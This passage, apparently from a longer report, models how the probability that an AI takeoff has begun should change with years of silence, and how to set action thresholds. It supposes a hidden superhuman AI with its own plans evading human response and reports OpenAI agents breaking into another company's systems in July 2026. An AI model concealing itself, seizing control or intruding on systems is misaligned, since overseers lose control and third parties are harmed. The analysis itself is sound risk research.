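The earlier sections describe the evidence as of December 2026. Someone who now thinks there is a 10% chance that a takeoff has begun will need a new figure in a year, even if the year brings no news. A simple model can show how that figure should change. The inputs below are invented unless a source is named, so the results illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates of the actual probability.

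Suppose that the onset rate, the chance per year that a takeoff begins if it hasn't begun yet, is a constant a. The chance that no takeoff has begun after t years is exp(−at), the same formula that gives the share of radioactive atoms left after t years. So the chance that one has begun is

P(begun by year t) = 1 − exp(−at)

With a = 0.2, this gives 18% after one year, 45% after three and 86% after ten.

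This probability can only rise if we ignore what people observe, which would be reasonable for someone who spent the ten years in a sealed room. But most people can see what is happening around them. If a takeoff had begun eight years ago, they would probably have recognised it by now, so each year without recognition is evidence that none has begun.

People can easily overlook the evidence from a search that has found nothing so far. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a letter is in a desk with eight drawers, with each drawer equally likely. You open seven drawers and find nothing. Many people given this problem thought the chance that the letter was in the desk was still 80%. It is now 10/30, or 33%, because the last drawer had a 10% chance at the start and the letter had a 20% chance of being somewhere else. Falk and Lipson (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless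 Search*, studied such searches, including waiting for a bus, and noted that the chance of success on the next step rises even while the overall chance of success falls. In the desk example, the next drawer's chance rises from 10% to 33%.

The opposite mistake is to treat a lack of evidence as a sign that something is hiding. In 1942 Earl Warren, later Chief Justice of the United States, argued that the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans suggested that a secret group was waiting to act. Yudkowsky's essay *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* grants that saboteurs might wait, but points out that a lack of sabotage is still more likely if there are no saboteurs.

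### Counting the years of silence

To include this evidence, let b be the recognition rate, the chance per year that people generally recognise a takeoff that has begun. The average recognition delay is 1/b years, or two years if b = 0.5.

Imagine many possible worlds, all starting without a takeoff. Let N be the share of worlds where no takeoff has begun yet, and U the share where one has begun but people haven't recognised it. In the remaining worlds they have. N shrinks as takeoffs begin. U grows by the same amount, but shrinks as people recognise takeoffs:

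dN/dt = −aN

dU/dt = aN − bU

Since there has been no general recognition, our world must belong to N or U. The probability p that a takeoff has begun is therefore U's share of those two groups:

p = U / (N + U)

The total N + U falls only when people recognise a takeoff, which happens at the rate bU. The usual rule for differentiating a fraction then gives

dp/dt = (aN − bU) / (N + U) + bU² / (N + U)²

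Because U/(N + U) is p and N/(N + U) is 1 − p, this becomes

dp/dt = a(1 − p) − bp + bp² = (1 − p)(a − bp)

New takeoffs raise p by a(1 − p) a year, and silence lowers it by bp(1 − p). If a is smaller than b, p rises until the two effects balance at p = a/b, which is the onset rate multiplied by the average delay in years. If a is equal to or larger than b, silence never fully offsets the new takeoffs, and p climbs towards 1.

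The exact solution, starting from p = 0, is simplest as odds (for a ≠ b):

p / (1 − p) = [a / (b − a)] × [1 − exp(−(b − a)t)]

| Years of silence | a = 0.2, ignoring silence | a = 0.2, b = 0.5 | a = 0.05, b = 1 | a = 0.5, b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 15% | 3% | 37% |
| 3 | 45% | 28% | 5% | 71% |
| 10 | 86% | 39% | 5% | 97% |
| Long run | 100% | 40% | 5% | 100% |

If a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, for example, then after three years 549 of every 1,000 worlds have had no takeoff, 217 have had one that people haven't recognised, and 234 have had one that people have recognised. Excluding the last group leaves 766 worlds, of which 217, or 28%, have had a takeoff.

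In the last column, takeoffs begin after an average of two years and take an average of five more to recognise. Only 22% of worlds go ten years without a recognised takeoff, and in nearly all of those a takeoff has already begun.

The equation is a special case of one that statisticians already use. In *Quickest Detection for a Poisson Process with a Phase-type Change-time Distribution*, Bayraktar and Sezer consider events that arrive at random, at a rate that changes at an unobservable moment. An observer wants to raise an alarm soon after the change without raising too many false alarms. If the event is recognition and its rate before the change is zero, their equation reduces to the one above.

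### Weak silences and false alarms

Silence is informative only if a takeoff was likely to be recognised. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence as a limit* shows that the less likely a piece of evidence was to appear, the less its absence should change anyone's mind. Half an hour without a bus tells you a lot if buses run every ten minutes, but very little if they run once a century, and a well-hidden AI is closer to the second case. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.01, p is 38% after ten years, compared with 39% from the formula that leaves out silence. For the hidden-AI version, p therefore depends almost entirely on the onset rate.

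People can also announce a takeoff that hasn't begun. Suppose prominent announcements come at a rate of 0.5 a year if a takeoff has begun and 0.2 a year if it hasn't. Bayraktar and Sezer's equation covers this case too, with b replaced by the difference between the two rates, 0.3. Silence is then weaker evidence that no takeoff has begun. With a = 0.2, p reaches 34% after three silent years instead of 28%. An announcement at that point multiplies the odds by 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and raises p to 56%.

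The factor of 2.5 is too high for announcements by Altman or Musk, who had reasons to say that a takeoff had begun whether or not it had. If such announcements came at a rate of 0.5 a year when a takeoff was underway and 0.45 a year when it wasn't, each would multiply the odds by only 1.1.

### An onset rate that rises

The onset rate probably rises over time, since AI methods improve and companies spend more each year. Suppose b stays at 0.5 while a starts at 0.05 and doubles every year.

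| Year | Onset rate | Where p would settle if the rate stopped rising | p at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 10% | 4% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.2 | 40% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 80% | 38% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 100% | 64% |

The probability lags behind its ceiling because takeoffs take time to accumulate. It still rises from 10% to 64% in three years without any new observations, so a person who believes the onset rate is rising this fast can't keep using the same figure.

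The rate also rises if a takeoff needs several steps. Bayraktar and Sezer allow for this by placing the change at the end of a series of hidden stages. Suppose a takeoff needs two steps averaging two and a half years each, so that the average wait is still five years. The onset rate starts at zero, because the first step has to happen before the second, and rises towards 0.4. With b = 0.5, p is 5% after one year, 23% after three and 54% after ten. With a single step and the same average wait, the figures were 15%, 28% and 39%. Two people who agree on the average time a takeoff takes to arrive and to be recognised could therefore still disagree about whether one has begun.

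### Adding other evidence

Evidence other than silence can be included by converting the probability to odds, multiplying by the likelihood ratio, and converting back. For example, a probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. If an observation is three times as likely when a takeoff has begun as when it hasn't, the odds become 3 to 19, and the probability becomes 3/22, or about 14%.

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled could be such an observation. Someone might estimate a 60% chance of such a finding if AI research had become self-reinforcing, and a 20% chance otherwise, since a new training method could also have caused the doubling. The ratio of the two chances is then 3.

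Christiano worked through a real update of this kind in 2023, using AI companies' revenue to assess whether a takeoff would be slow or fast, rather than whether one had begun. On the slow view, general AI systems would earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before economic growth became explosive. On the fast view, they would earn less by that point, but it was unclear how much less, so Christiano assumed that each of the six factors of ten between $10 million and $10 trillion a year was equally likely.

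Christiano guessed that AI revenue would be about $1 billion in 2023, which is two of the six tenfold steps up from $10 million. On the fast view, there was a one in three chance that explosive growth would come before revenue reached $1 billion, so the chance of seeing that revenue first was two thirds. On the slow view, it was practically certain. The likelihood ratio was therefore 1 ÷ 2/3, or 1.5, which would raise an undecided person's probability of a slow takeoff from 50% to 60%. At $100 billion, the ratio would be 3 and the probability 75%.

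AI revenue has since grown roughly that far. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026) cites a report that Anthropic's revenue alone was approaching $45 billion a year in early May. One commenter on an internet forum put the revenue of all AI companies at about 0.4% of US GDP, or roughly $135 billion.

A critic who expects a fast takeoff replied to Christiano that expecting one implies no prediction about revenue. The critic doesn't regard today's language models as early forms of AGI, so their sales have no bearing on how quickly AGI will take off. The critic compared this to the law of conservation of energy, which doesn't predict the half-life of tritium and shouldn't be read as implicitly predicting every half-life from a femtosecond to the lifetime of the universe. The critic also thought that $1 billion in revenue was never in doubt, since translation alone is worth about $60 billion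 a year and tourists were already using bad machine translation in the 1990s.

Christiano answered that anyone who predicts a fast takeoff is also predicting that weaker AI won't transform the world first. Some level of AI revenue must therefore count against a fast takeoff, even if all of that evidence comes as revenue grows from $1 trillion to $10 trillion.

I think the critic is right about the size of the update so far, and Christiano is right that an update must eventually come. If believers in a fast takeoff always expected AI to earn at least $100 billion first, the ratio up to that point is 1 rather than 3. But nobody can check what they expected, because few of them wrote it down.

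Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano wrote in advance that if it did, the chance of a "hard" (very fast) takeoff might rise from 30% to 50%. AI reached the standard in time. That rise multiplies the odds of a hard takeoff by about 2.3, which nearly cancels a ratio of 3 in favour of a slow takeoff.

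Both updates matter here mainly because they affect the recognition rate. A slow takeoff would show up in sales and wages for years, while a fast one might show few signs until late.

### Where an onset rate could come from

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to forecast AGI with almost no information about how AI works. The forecast used only three facts: how long people had been trying to build AGI, how much research and computing power they had put in, and that they hadn't succeeded.

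The starting point is a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. If something has happened s times in n trials, the chance that it happens in the next one is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the same as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The field of AI research dates from 1956, so by 2020 there had been 64 years of trying without success. The rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036.

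Davidson considered this much too high. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that the same rule would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and 91% within ten years. Davidson instead used a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, based partly on how long other ambitious technologies had taken. If the first-year chance is 1 in 300, the simplest version of the method gives a chance of 1/(300 + n) for the next year after n failed years. After 64 failed years, the chance for the next year is 1 in 364, and the total chance by 2036 is about 4%.

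The result is higher if a trial is a 1% increase in total research or in the computing power behind the largest AI system, instead of a calendar year, because both have grown so fast that a single recent year contains many trials. Combining these approaches, Davidson reached a central estimate of 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. At a constant rate over sixteen years, 8% is about 0.5% a year. With an average recognition delay of two years, p would never rise above about 1%.

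All of these calculations assume that AGI hasn't arrived, and count every past year as a known failure. Whether a takeoff has already begun is the question here. The assumption has little effect on the onset rate. If nobody could be sure about the last two years, there would be 62 known failures instead of 64, and the chance would be 1 in 362 instead of 1 in 364. But the assumption sets the probability that AGI already exists at zero, so Davidson's method can supply a but not b.

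The method also doesn't account for how close AI seems to be to AGI. Epoch AI thought in 2022 that this omission made the near-term forecasts too high, because AI was then far less capable than AGI. By late 2026, OpenAI's agents were finishing almost half of the short research tasks that staff gave them, so the omission now makes the forecasts too low.

Forecasters who use such evidence estimate far higher rates. AI Futures Project predicts when AI will reach a milestone called Automated Coder, at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In mid-2026 one of its forecasters gave this a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, assuming that only technical limits slow AI down. The first figure implies a rate of about 0.26 a year, roughly fifty times Davidson's. With a two-year delay, the ceiling would be 52% instead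 of 1%. The two figures together imply that the rate falls to about 0.14 a year after 2030, which makes sense if not reaching the milestone by then would suggest that the problem is harder than it looks.

These rates can change quickly. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. If the rate is assumed to be constant, those medians correspond to about 0.18 and 0.31 a year. With the same two-year delay, the ceiling would rise from 36% to 62%.

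Epoch AI's *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* argues for a much longer wait, of decades, although a naive extrapolation of Nvidia's revenue suggests a shorter one. The essay estimates that wages for work that could be done remotely total about $20 trillion a year worldwide, and the extrapolation reaches that figure in seven or eight years. A median wait of twenty years would mean an onset rate of about 0.035 and a ceiling of 7%.

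### How the model fails

In the model, a takeoff begins at a single moment, but a real takeoff may not. AI Futures Project places Automated Coder in the future, yet in mid-2026 it dropped a simplifying assumption that AI wasn't already speeding up progress. Its forecasters think something has begun by the weak research test, but not by a test that requires Automated Coder. An onset rate for one of these events can't be used for the other.

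Recognition isn't a single event either. A person who counts announcements by the heads of AI companies as recognition can't also treat the last few years as a period without any.

The two rates are guesses, and we can't tell which is which from the silence, however long it lasts. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the chance of ten silent years is 22%. Swapping the rates leaves that chance unchanged, because it depends on the total wait for both events, whatever their order. But p is 39% with the original rates and 97% with them swapped.

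Someone who isn't sure of b should work with the range of possible values instead of their average. *Adaptive Poisson disorder problem* covers this case, where the rate after the change is unknown. For example, if a = 0.2 and the average recognition delay is equally likely to be one year or ten, the recognition rate is either 1 or 0.1. Using the average of those rates, 0.55, gives a p of 36% after ten silent years. Allowing for both rates gives 65%, because ten years of silence is much more likely if recognition is slow, which raises the chance of the slow rate from 50% to 78%.

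A constant recognition rate is also unrealistic, because a takeoff should get easier to see as it grows. If recognition always took exactly two years, any unrecognised takeoff must have begun within the last two years. With a = 0.2, p would then stop rising at 1 − exp(−0.4), or 33%, instead of 40%, and it would stay below 1 however high the onset rate was. So p climbs towards certainty only if some takeoffs stay unrecognised for a very long time, which is plausible for a hidden AI but not for a process that doubles the economy.

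Counting the same evidence twice is perhaps the easiest mistake. Three independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, raise a probability of 5% to 59%. If all three have the same cause, such as one company's improved training method, they should raise it only to about 14%. AI Futures Project extrapolated from the length of coding tasks AI can complete, from how much AI speeds up programmers, and from revenue. The three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But all three rely on the same model of how fast AI improves, so an error in that model would shift the dates together. The group also admits it may have unconsciously chosen inputs that fit its existing views.

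The same problem arises when someone takes an onset rate from a recent forecast and then updates it on the news. If the forecast already uses AI revenue, applying a further likelihood ratio of 3 for high revenue would wrongly raise 28% to 54%. Similarly, b already includes much of the weight of ordinary GDP growth, since that growth is one reason people haven't recognised a takeoff.

Finally, one value of p blends the three versions of the hypothesis, which need different rates. The table gives each an invented pair.

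| Version | Onset rate | Recognition rate | p after 3 silent years | p after 10 silent years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research speedup | 0.3 | 1 | 27% | 30% | 30% |
| Hidden AI | 0.01 | 0.05 | 3% | 8% | 20% |
| Point of no return | 0.05 | 0.1 | 12% | 28% | 50% |

With these inputs, the research-speedup version is more than twice as likely as the point-of-no-return version after three years, but the two are almost equally likely after ten.

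## Does a small probability change what a person should do?

A probability matters to a decision only if it could change the decision. Whether someone should act on a 3% chance that a takeoff has begun depends on what they would gain by acting if it has and what they would waste if it hasn't.

### The action threshold

Suppose an action leaves a person better off by B if a takeoff has begun, after paying for the action itself, and worse off by C if it hasn't. If the probability that a takeoff has begun is p, the expected gain is pB and the expected loss is (1 − p)C. The action is worth taking when

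pB > (1 − p)C

Collecting the terms in p gives p(B + C) > C, so the person should act when

p > C / (B + C)

This level is the action threshold. Doctors use the same rule when they must choose a treatment before they are sure of the diagnosis. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer described it in 1975. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where H is the harm of treating a patient who doesn't have the disease. The two formulas are equal if C replaces H. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives malaria as an example of a low threshold. Malaria can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it isn't very probable. They want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

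The table applies the rule to three actions, with invented values of B and C. The last four columns show the expected net gain at different probabilities.

| Action | B | C | Threshold | p = 1% | p = 3% | p = 5% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap precaution | 100 | 2 | 2% | −1.0 | +1.1 | +3.1 | +8.2 |
| Leaving a career | 100 | 50 | 33% | −48.5 | −45.5 | −42.5 | −35.0 |
| Action that can't help | 0 | 2 | 100% | −2.0 | −1.9 | −1.9 | −1.8 |

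Someone whose probability rises from 1% to 3% should start taking the precaution. A rise from 5% to 10% is larger but changes none of these decisions, because the precaution was already worth taking and leaving a career still isn't. An action with B = 0 is never worth taking, however strong the evidence.

The threshold is only as accurate as the guesses for B and C. If the precaution is worth 10 instead of 100, its threshold rises from 2% to 17%. People who agree about AI can still have different thresholds because they weigh the precaution's benefits and downsides differently. Djulbegovic and colleagues built patients' own values into the formula for this reason. A person who minds the downsides twice as much would use C = 4, which gives a threshold of almost 4%.

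They also warn that the formula fails when doctors define a disease by the outcome the treatment is meant to prevent, because the same fact then affects both p and B. The point-of-no-return version of the hypothesis has this problem. It is true only if people have already lost most of their influence over AI, so anyone deciding whether to campaign for a new law has to estimate what the campaign would achieve in that case. It would probably achieve much less than if people still had their influence.

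### When to find out more

A person who is unsure can also look for more evidence before deciding. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes how doctors use two thresholds. They do nothing below the lower one, treat above the higher one, and investigate further between the two.

Suppose the person thinking of leaving a career puts the probability of a takeoff at 20%. Leaving now would have an expected value of −20, so staying is better. But the person can give up 3 units of value, perhaps by spending a few weeks learning to read the technical evidence, to get a fairly reliable answer about whether a takeoff has begun. The answer is "yes" 80% of the time if a takeoff has begun and 20% of the time if it hasn't.

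Out of 100 such cases, a takeoff has begun in 20, and the answer is "yes" in 16 of them. It is also "yes" in 16 of the other 80. Someone who leaves only after a "yes" therefore gains 100 in 16 cases and loses 50 in another 16, for an average gain of 8 across all 100 cases. Subtracting 3 for getting the evidence leaves a gain of 5. With these numbers, finding out more is the best choice whenever p is between 14% and 62%. Staying without investigating is better below that range, and leaving at once is better above it.

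Evidence is worth gathering only if it could change the decision, as *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes about medical tests. The same investigation would be useless to someone who starts at a probability of 10% and is considering the precaution with the 2% threshold. Even a "no" would lower the probability only to 2.7%, so the person should take the precaution and skip the research. In the strictest form of the hidden-AI version, every observation has a likelihood ratio of 1, so no evidence is worth gathering.

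### When to stop watching

Evidence about a takeoff arrives over years, not all at once as in the example, and waiting for more of it leaves less time to act. Statisticians study this trade-off in the theory of quickest change detection, which grew out of quality control in factories. An observer watches noisy readings from a process that changes at some unknown moment, and wants to raise an alarm soon after the change but not before it.

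*Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) illustrates how hard it can be to detect a small change. Its example uses random numbers with an average of 0 at first and 0.1 from the 500th onwards. The numbers vary so much that nobody could see the change on a graph. The estimated probability that the average had changed, updated with each number, stayed near zero before the change and passed 80% about 500 numbers after it.

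The mathematician Albert Shiryaev worked out the best rule for such cases in a paper published in 1963. If a false alarm costs 1 and each unit of delay after a real change costs c, the aim is to make this total as small as possible:

probability of a false alarm + c × average delay

Shiryaev's rule is to keep updating the probability that the change has happened and to raise the alarm when it first reaches a set level, which depends on how harmful delay is. In *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models*, Liang (2026) calculated this level for an onset rate of 0.05, which we can read as 5% a year.

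| Cost of a year's delay (false alarm = 1) | Raise the alarm when p reaches | Lowest level that could make sense |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 9% |
| 1 | 7% | 5% |
| 2 | 3% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 1.1% | 1.0% |

The last column comes from comparing an alarm now with an alarm a moment later. If the change hasn't happened yet, it may happen in that moment, so waiting could turn a false alarm into a correct one. This benefit is worth λ(1 − p) per year, where λ is the onset rate. If the change has already happened, waiting only adds delay, with an expected loss of cp per year. Waiting is better as long as p is below λ/(c + λ), which is the action threshold again, with c in place of B and λ in place of C. The best level is higher because the observer also learns by waiting.

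Waiting for near-certainty delays the detection of a change. In simulations by Veeravalli and Banerjee in which the change was much easier to see, an observer who accepted a 12% chance of a false alarm noticed the change after about 7 readings on average. Cutting the chance to 0.6% doubled the delay to 14 readings, and cutting it to 0.06% added almost 5 more. If each reading carried half as much information, the delays would be up to twice as long. Evidence about AI is often weak, so a person who insists on being sure should expect to recognize a takeoff very late.

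The mathematics doesn't transfer directly to personal decisions. It assumes the observer knows how the readings behave before and after the change, and nobody has records of earlier takeoffs to learn this from. It also assumes an alarm one day early is as wasteful as one ten years early. But many precautions taken a year before a takeoff would still work when it came, which is a reason to act at a lower probability than Liang's figures suggest.

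The habit of choosing a level in advance and acting when the probability first reaches it does carry over. A person who has written down "I will start looking for other work at 20%" will find it harder to decide, on reaching 20%, that 30% would be more sensible. The probability may also reach that level without any dramatic news. If takeoffs begin at a rate of 0.2 a year and people recognise them at a rate of 0.5 a year, the probability that one is underway passes 33% after about four and a half years in which nobody recognises one.

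### Steps that people can undo

Shiryaev's observer raises one alarm and stops. *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2007) considers an observer who can reset the alarm after a mistake and keep watching. If it is extremely important to catch the real change quickly, many false alarms may be worth accepting.

For an individual, the equivalent is a reversible step. Suppose the person thinking of leaving a career could instead take a year's unpaid leave to try the new work, with a guaranteed job to come back to. If a takeoff has begun, they gain 80 instead of 100, because they start with less commitment. If it hasn't, they lose 5 instead of 50. The threshold for taking leave is 5/85, or about 6%.

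The option of taking leave changes two earlier conclusions. A rise from 5% to 10% now matters, because it crosses the new threshold. Resigning is no longer the best choice at 33%, because taking leave is better until p reaches 69%. A reversible option therefore makes it sensible to act at a lower probability and to put off the drastic step until the probability is higher. People who see only two choices, carrying on as before or giving up everything, should look for one in between before they argue about the exact probability.

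Some steps, such as public warnings, look reversible but aren't. In April 2022, a writer on an internet forum who had read a week's worth of new AI papers estimated a more than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. The writer called on the leaders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good, to sound a "fire alarm" and switch to campaigning among AI researchers for limits on computing power. The writer argued that there was no risk of crying wolf, because even if AI hadn't become dangerous in three years, the changes would be large enough to prove the warning right.

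One well-connected member of the movement replied that the post contained no plan, and that an alarm would probably use up the movement's credibility, achieve nothing and perhaps leave people less able to think carefully. Another reader expected that a successful alarm would lead governments to pass hasty, badly aimed bans and shift power from researchers to agencies outside the movement's control. The writer soon withdrew the call, describing the post as "rash and ill-conceived", but stood by the probability.

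The forecast has held up better than the call to action. It covers April 2025 to April 2029, and in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. A 30% probability would have justified many easy precautions. But the post didn't propose an action with a clear benefit, and the writer mistakenly set C at roughly zero. If a false alarm halves the attention people give the next warning, and that warning would have been worth 60, then C includes a loss of 30. The writer probably recovered some of this loss by retracting the alarm, which one reader praised.

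### Is 1% small enough to ignore?

People usually take a 1% chance of something terrible seriously. They insure their homes, although the chance of a serious fire in any one year is well below 1%. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* puts the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash at about 1 in 100, which makes it sensible to wear a seatbelt on every journey even though the risk on each one is tiny.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, killing seven people, NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, but its engineers thought the chance was about 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price suggests that rate as a very crude upper limit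 for the risk we should accept from AI that could threaten the whole human species.

Price anticipates the objection that engineers have objective probabilities, whereas people who worry about AI have only opinions. But the shuttle's engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either. Risk managers often have to work with rough expert judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice.

This is a good argument for taking a 1% chance seriously, but it doesn't show which actions are worth taking. Delaying a shuttle launch until warmer weather does little harm, while halting AI research around the world could do a great deal, so a chance of disaster high enough to justify the delay may be too low to justify the halt. The chance of catastrophe is also lower than the chance that a takeoff has begun, because a takeoff might not end badly. If there is a 1% chance that one has begun, and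 one takeoff in ten ends in catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe from a takeoff already underway is 0.1%.

Critics sometimes dismiss this way of thinking as "Pascal's mugging", a term Yudkowsky introduced in a 2007 post, *Pascal’s Mugging*. Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a dialogue, *Pascal’s mugging*. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to reward him the next day. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that this is true, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The expected gain is 100 happy days, and the contents of the wallet are worth only one happy day, so Pascal hands it over.

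The mugger wins by choosing the size of the reward after hearing the probability. If Pascal had said 1 in a quintillion, the mugger could have promised a larger reward. A person who puts the chance of a takeoff at 1% based on research data is in a different position, because nobody invented the stakes to make up for a low probability. The encyclopedia entry *Pascal's mugging* notes that people wrongly apply the term to cases where the stakes are high but the probability isn't tiny.

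Some philosophers would avoid the mugging by treating very small probabilities as zero, a view Monton defends in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. The difficulty is choosing the threshold. According to *summary tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, which describes the philosopher Kosonen's work, the eighteenth-century scholar Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000 and Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768, while Monton considers the choice "subjective within reason". All of these views are controversial. Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that there are troubling consequences both for "timid" theories, which can pass up enormous gains for slightly better odds, and for "reckless" ones, which can risk everything on a tiny chance. Someone deciding what to do about a 1% chance doesn't need to settle this dispute, because 1% is a hundred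 times Buffon's threshold.

The problem can return when one person considers how much difference they can make alone. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger no longer appeals to magic, but to plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action will affect it. Even a large sum of money may have a small effect. Kosonen conservatively estimates that spending a billion dollars on AI safety would lower the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. A reduction of that size would be too small to count under Buffon's limit but not under Condorcet's.

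One approach is to consider what everyone's efforts could achieve together. A commenter on another forum imagined people spending $70 billion over twenty years to prevent extinction, in ten million grants of $7,000. If each grant had a 1 in 10 million chance of making the difference, together they would have a good chance of success, and each donor would be paying a fair share of something worthwhile. The commenter would be much more sceptical if each grant had a 1 in a trillion chance, because all the money together would then have only a 1 in 100,000 chance. Looking at the combined effort seems a better test than the size of any one person's contribution, though it helps only if other people do contribute.

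This reasoning applies to efforts to change the outcome for everyone. If a person saves some money in case a takeoff disrupts their job, the savings can be useful even if that person has no effect on the future of AI.

### Acting on a range of dates

A person who decides that a takeoff probably hasn't begun still has to plan for when it might. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Toby Ord argues that people should plan for a wide range of dates instead of choosing one. He defines transformative AI as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. His median date for its arrival is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now.

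Ord thinks even forecasters known for expecting AI soon give wide ranges for when it will arrive. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that AI matching top human experts at almost every cognitive task would arrive during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later. Someone who planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would have a 65% chance of being unprepared under this forecast.

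Policymakers can respond badly to this much uncertainty in two ways. They can choose whichever plausible date they like best, as a mayor might ignore a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year because experts think it may not. Or they can wait for the uncertainty to go away, but Ord thinks it probably won't until the events are about to happen, when only the crudest responses will be left.

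Ord recommends that governments and researchers hedge by preparing for an early arrival of transformative AI more than its probability alone would justify, because people would be least ready for it then. But Ord warns people who already work on AI risk not to abandon every slow project. A book takes about five years to have much effect, and Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. If transformative AI would make the book worthless, the book still keeps 80% of its expected value.

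Someone who thinks a takeoff may already be under way should lower their estimate of what a long project is worth, because it is more likely to be finished too late. If a book would be worth 100 when finished in time, a 20% chance of being too late reduces its expected value to 80, and a 40% chance reduces it to 60. The change from 20% to 40% affects the decision only if the writer's next best project is worth between 60 and 80. Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. He guesses that a project that takes five to ten years to pay off would still be the best choice about half the time, even after allowing for the chance that AI arrives first.

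## Why do some argue that it makes no practical difference?

Even a high probability of takeoff makes no practical difference to a person who would do the same thing either way. Some people think this is true of almost everyone, though for very different reasons.

### When nothing would help

Suppose an AI far more capable than any person already exists, has plans of its own and is hiding. It has presumably allowed for anything people might try. Changing jobs or campaigning for a law would have no effect, so a person may as well carry on as before.

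The possibility that every effort would fail equally gives no reason to prefer one effort to another, so it can't outweigh the cases where effort works. Suppose a campaign takes up free time worth 2 and produces a benefit worth 10 if people can still influence events, but nothing if they can't. With a 10% chance that they can't, the expected benefit is 9, and the campaign stays worthwhile until that chance passes 80%. Someone who puts the chance of an unbeatable hidden AI at 1% should change almost nothing because of it.

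Philosophers have debated a more extreme version of this problem. In *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, Ross (2006) considered theories on which no action is ever better or worse than another, and argued that we must reject them as a basis for action however probable they are. William MacAskill objected in *The Infectiousness of Nihilism* (2013) that the principle behind this argument leads to preference cycles, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. MacAskill also thought that nihilism is "infectious", because if there is some chance that nothing has any value, it is unclear how to work out the expected value of anything. The hidden-AI case avoids this difficulty because a future under an AI's control could still be good or bad, so the benefit of acting is zero instead of undefined.

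The argument from helplessness also assumes a strange kind of AI, since one that could defeat any response would have little reason to hide. The AI in the game *Endgame: Singularity* hides because people could easily stop it. A real AI might hide only to avoid the trouble of a fight, but that would mean people could still make things harder for it.

Even people who can't protect themselves from a takeoff may have reason to change their plans. Issawiki's *Importance of knowing about AI takeoff* suggests that in a sudden takeoff people probably can't protect themselves, so they should spend their resources on reducing the danger for everyone or on enjoying the present. Personal preparation becomes relatively more important in a more gradual takeoff. Someone who was certain that an unbeatable AI would soon act should at least stop paying into a pension.

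So the argument works only against attempts to change the outcome, and only if the hidden AI is unbeatable or people have lost all their influence. The point-of-no-return version requires only that they have lost most of it, and a research speedup alone doesn't make anyone helpless.

### "Already" and "soon"

People who expect a takeoff within a few years make a more practical argument. They have already thought about their savings and careers, and may have changed both. If they learned that the takeoff had started last spring, they might have no further changes to make.

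Suppose a person is saving money in case a takeoff disrupts their work. They give a 3% chance that one has already begun, a 30% chance that one will begin within two years, and a 67% chance that one will begin later or never. Their estimate that a takeoff will be underway within two years is therefore 33%. Proof that none had begun yet would lower that estimate only to 31% (30/97). The chance that a takeoff will begin within two years is enough to justify nearly all the preparations that the chance of one already being underway could justify.

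One AI safety researcher gave a similar answer when someone on an internet forum asked how various discoveries would affect researchers' plans. The researcher would not act any differently after learning that economic growth would peak at half the expected rate during a takeoff, because everything that mattered would have happened well before the peak. Even halving the time until every forecast date would probably not change much. It would make influence over AI developers more important, but the researcher was already well placed to influence them.

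The researcher often acts on "10% timelines", planning for the date by which transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving. For someone who plans this way, news that sounds alarming can mean they have more time than they planned for. For example, if they learned that transformative AI would arrive exactly halfway between now and their median date, that could still be later than the date they were planning for.

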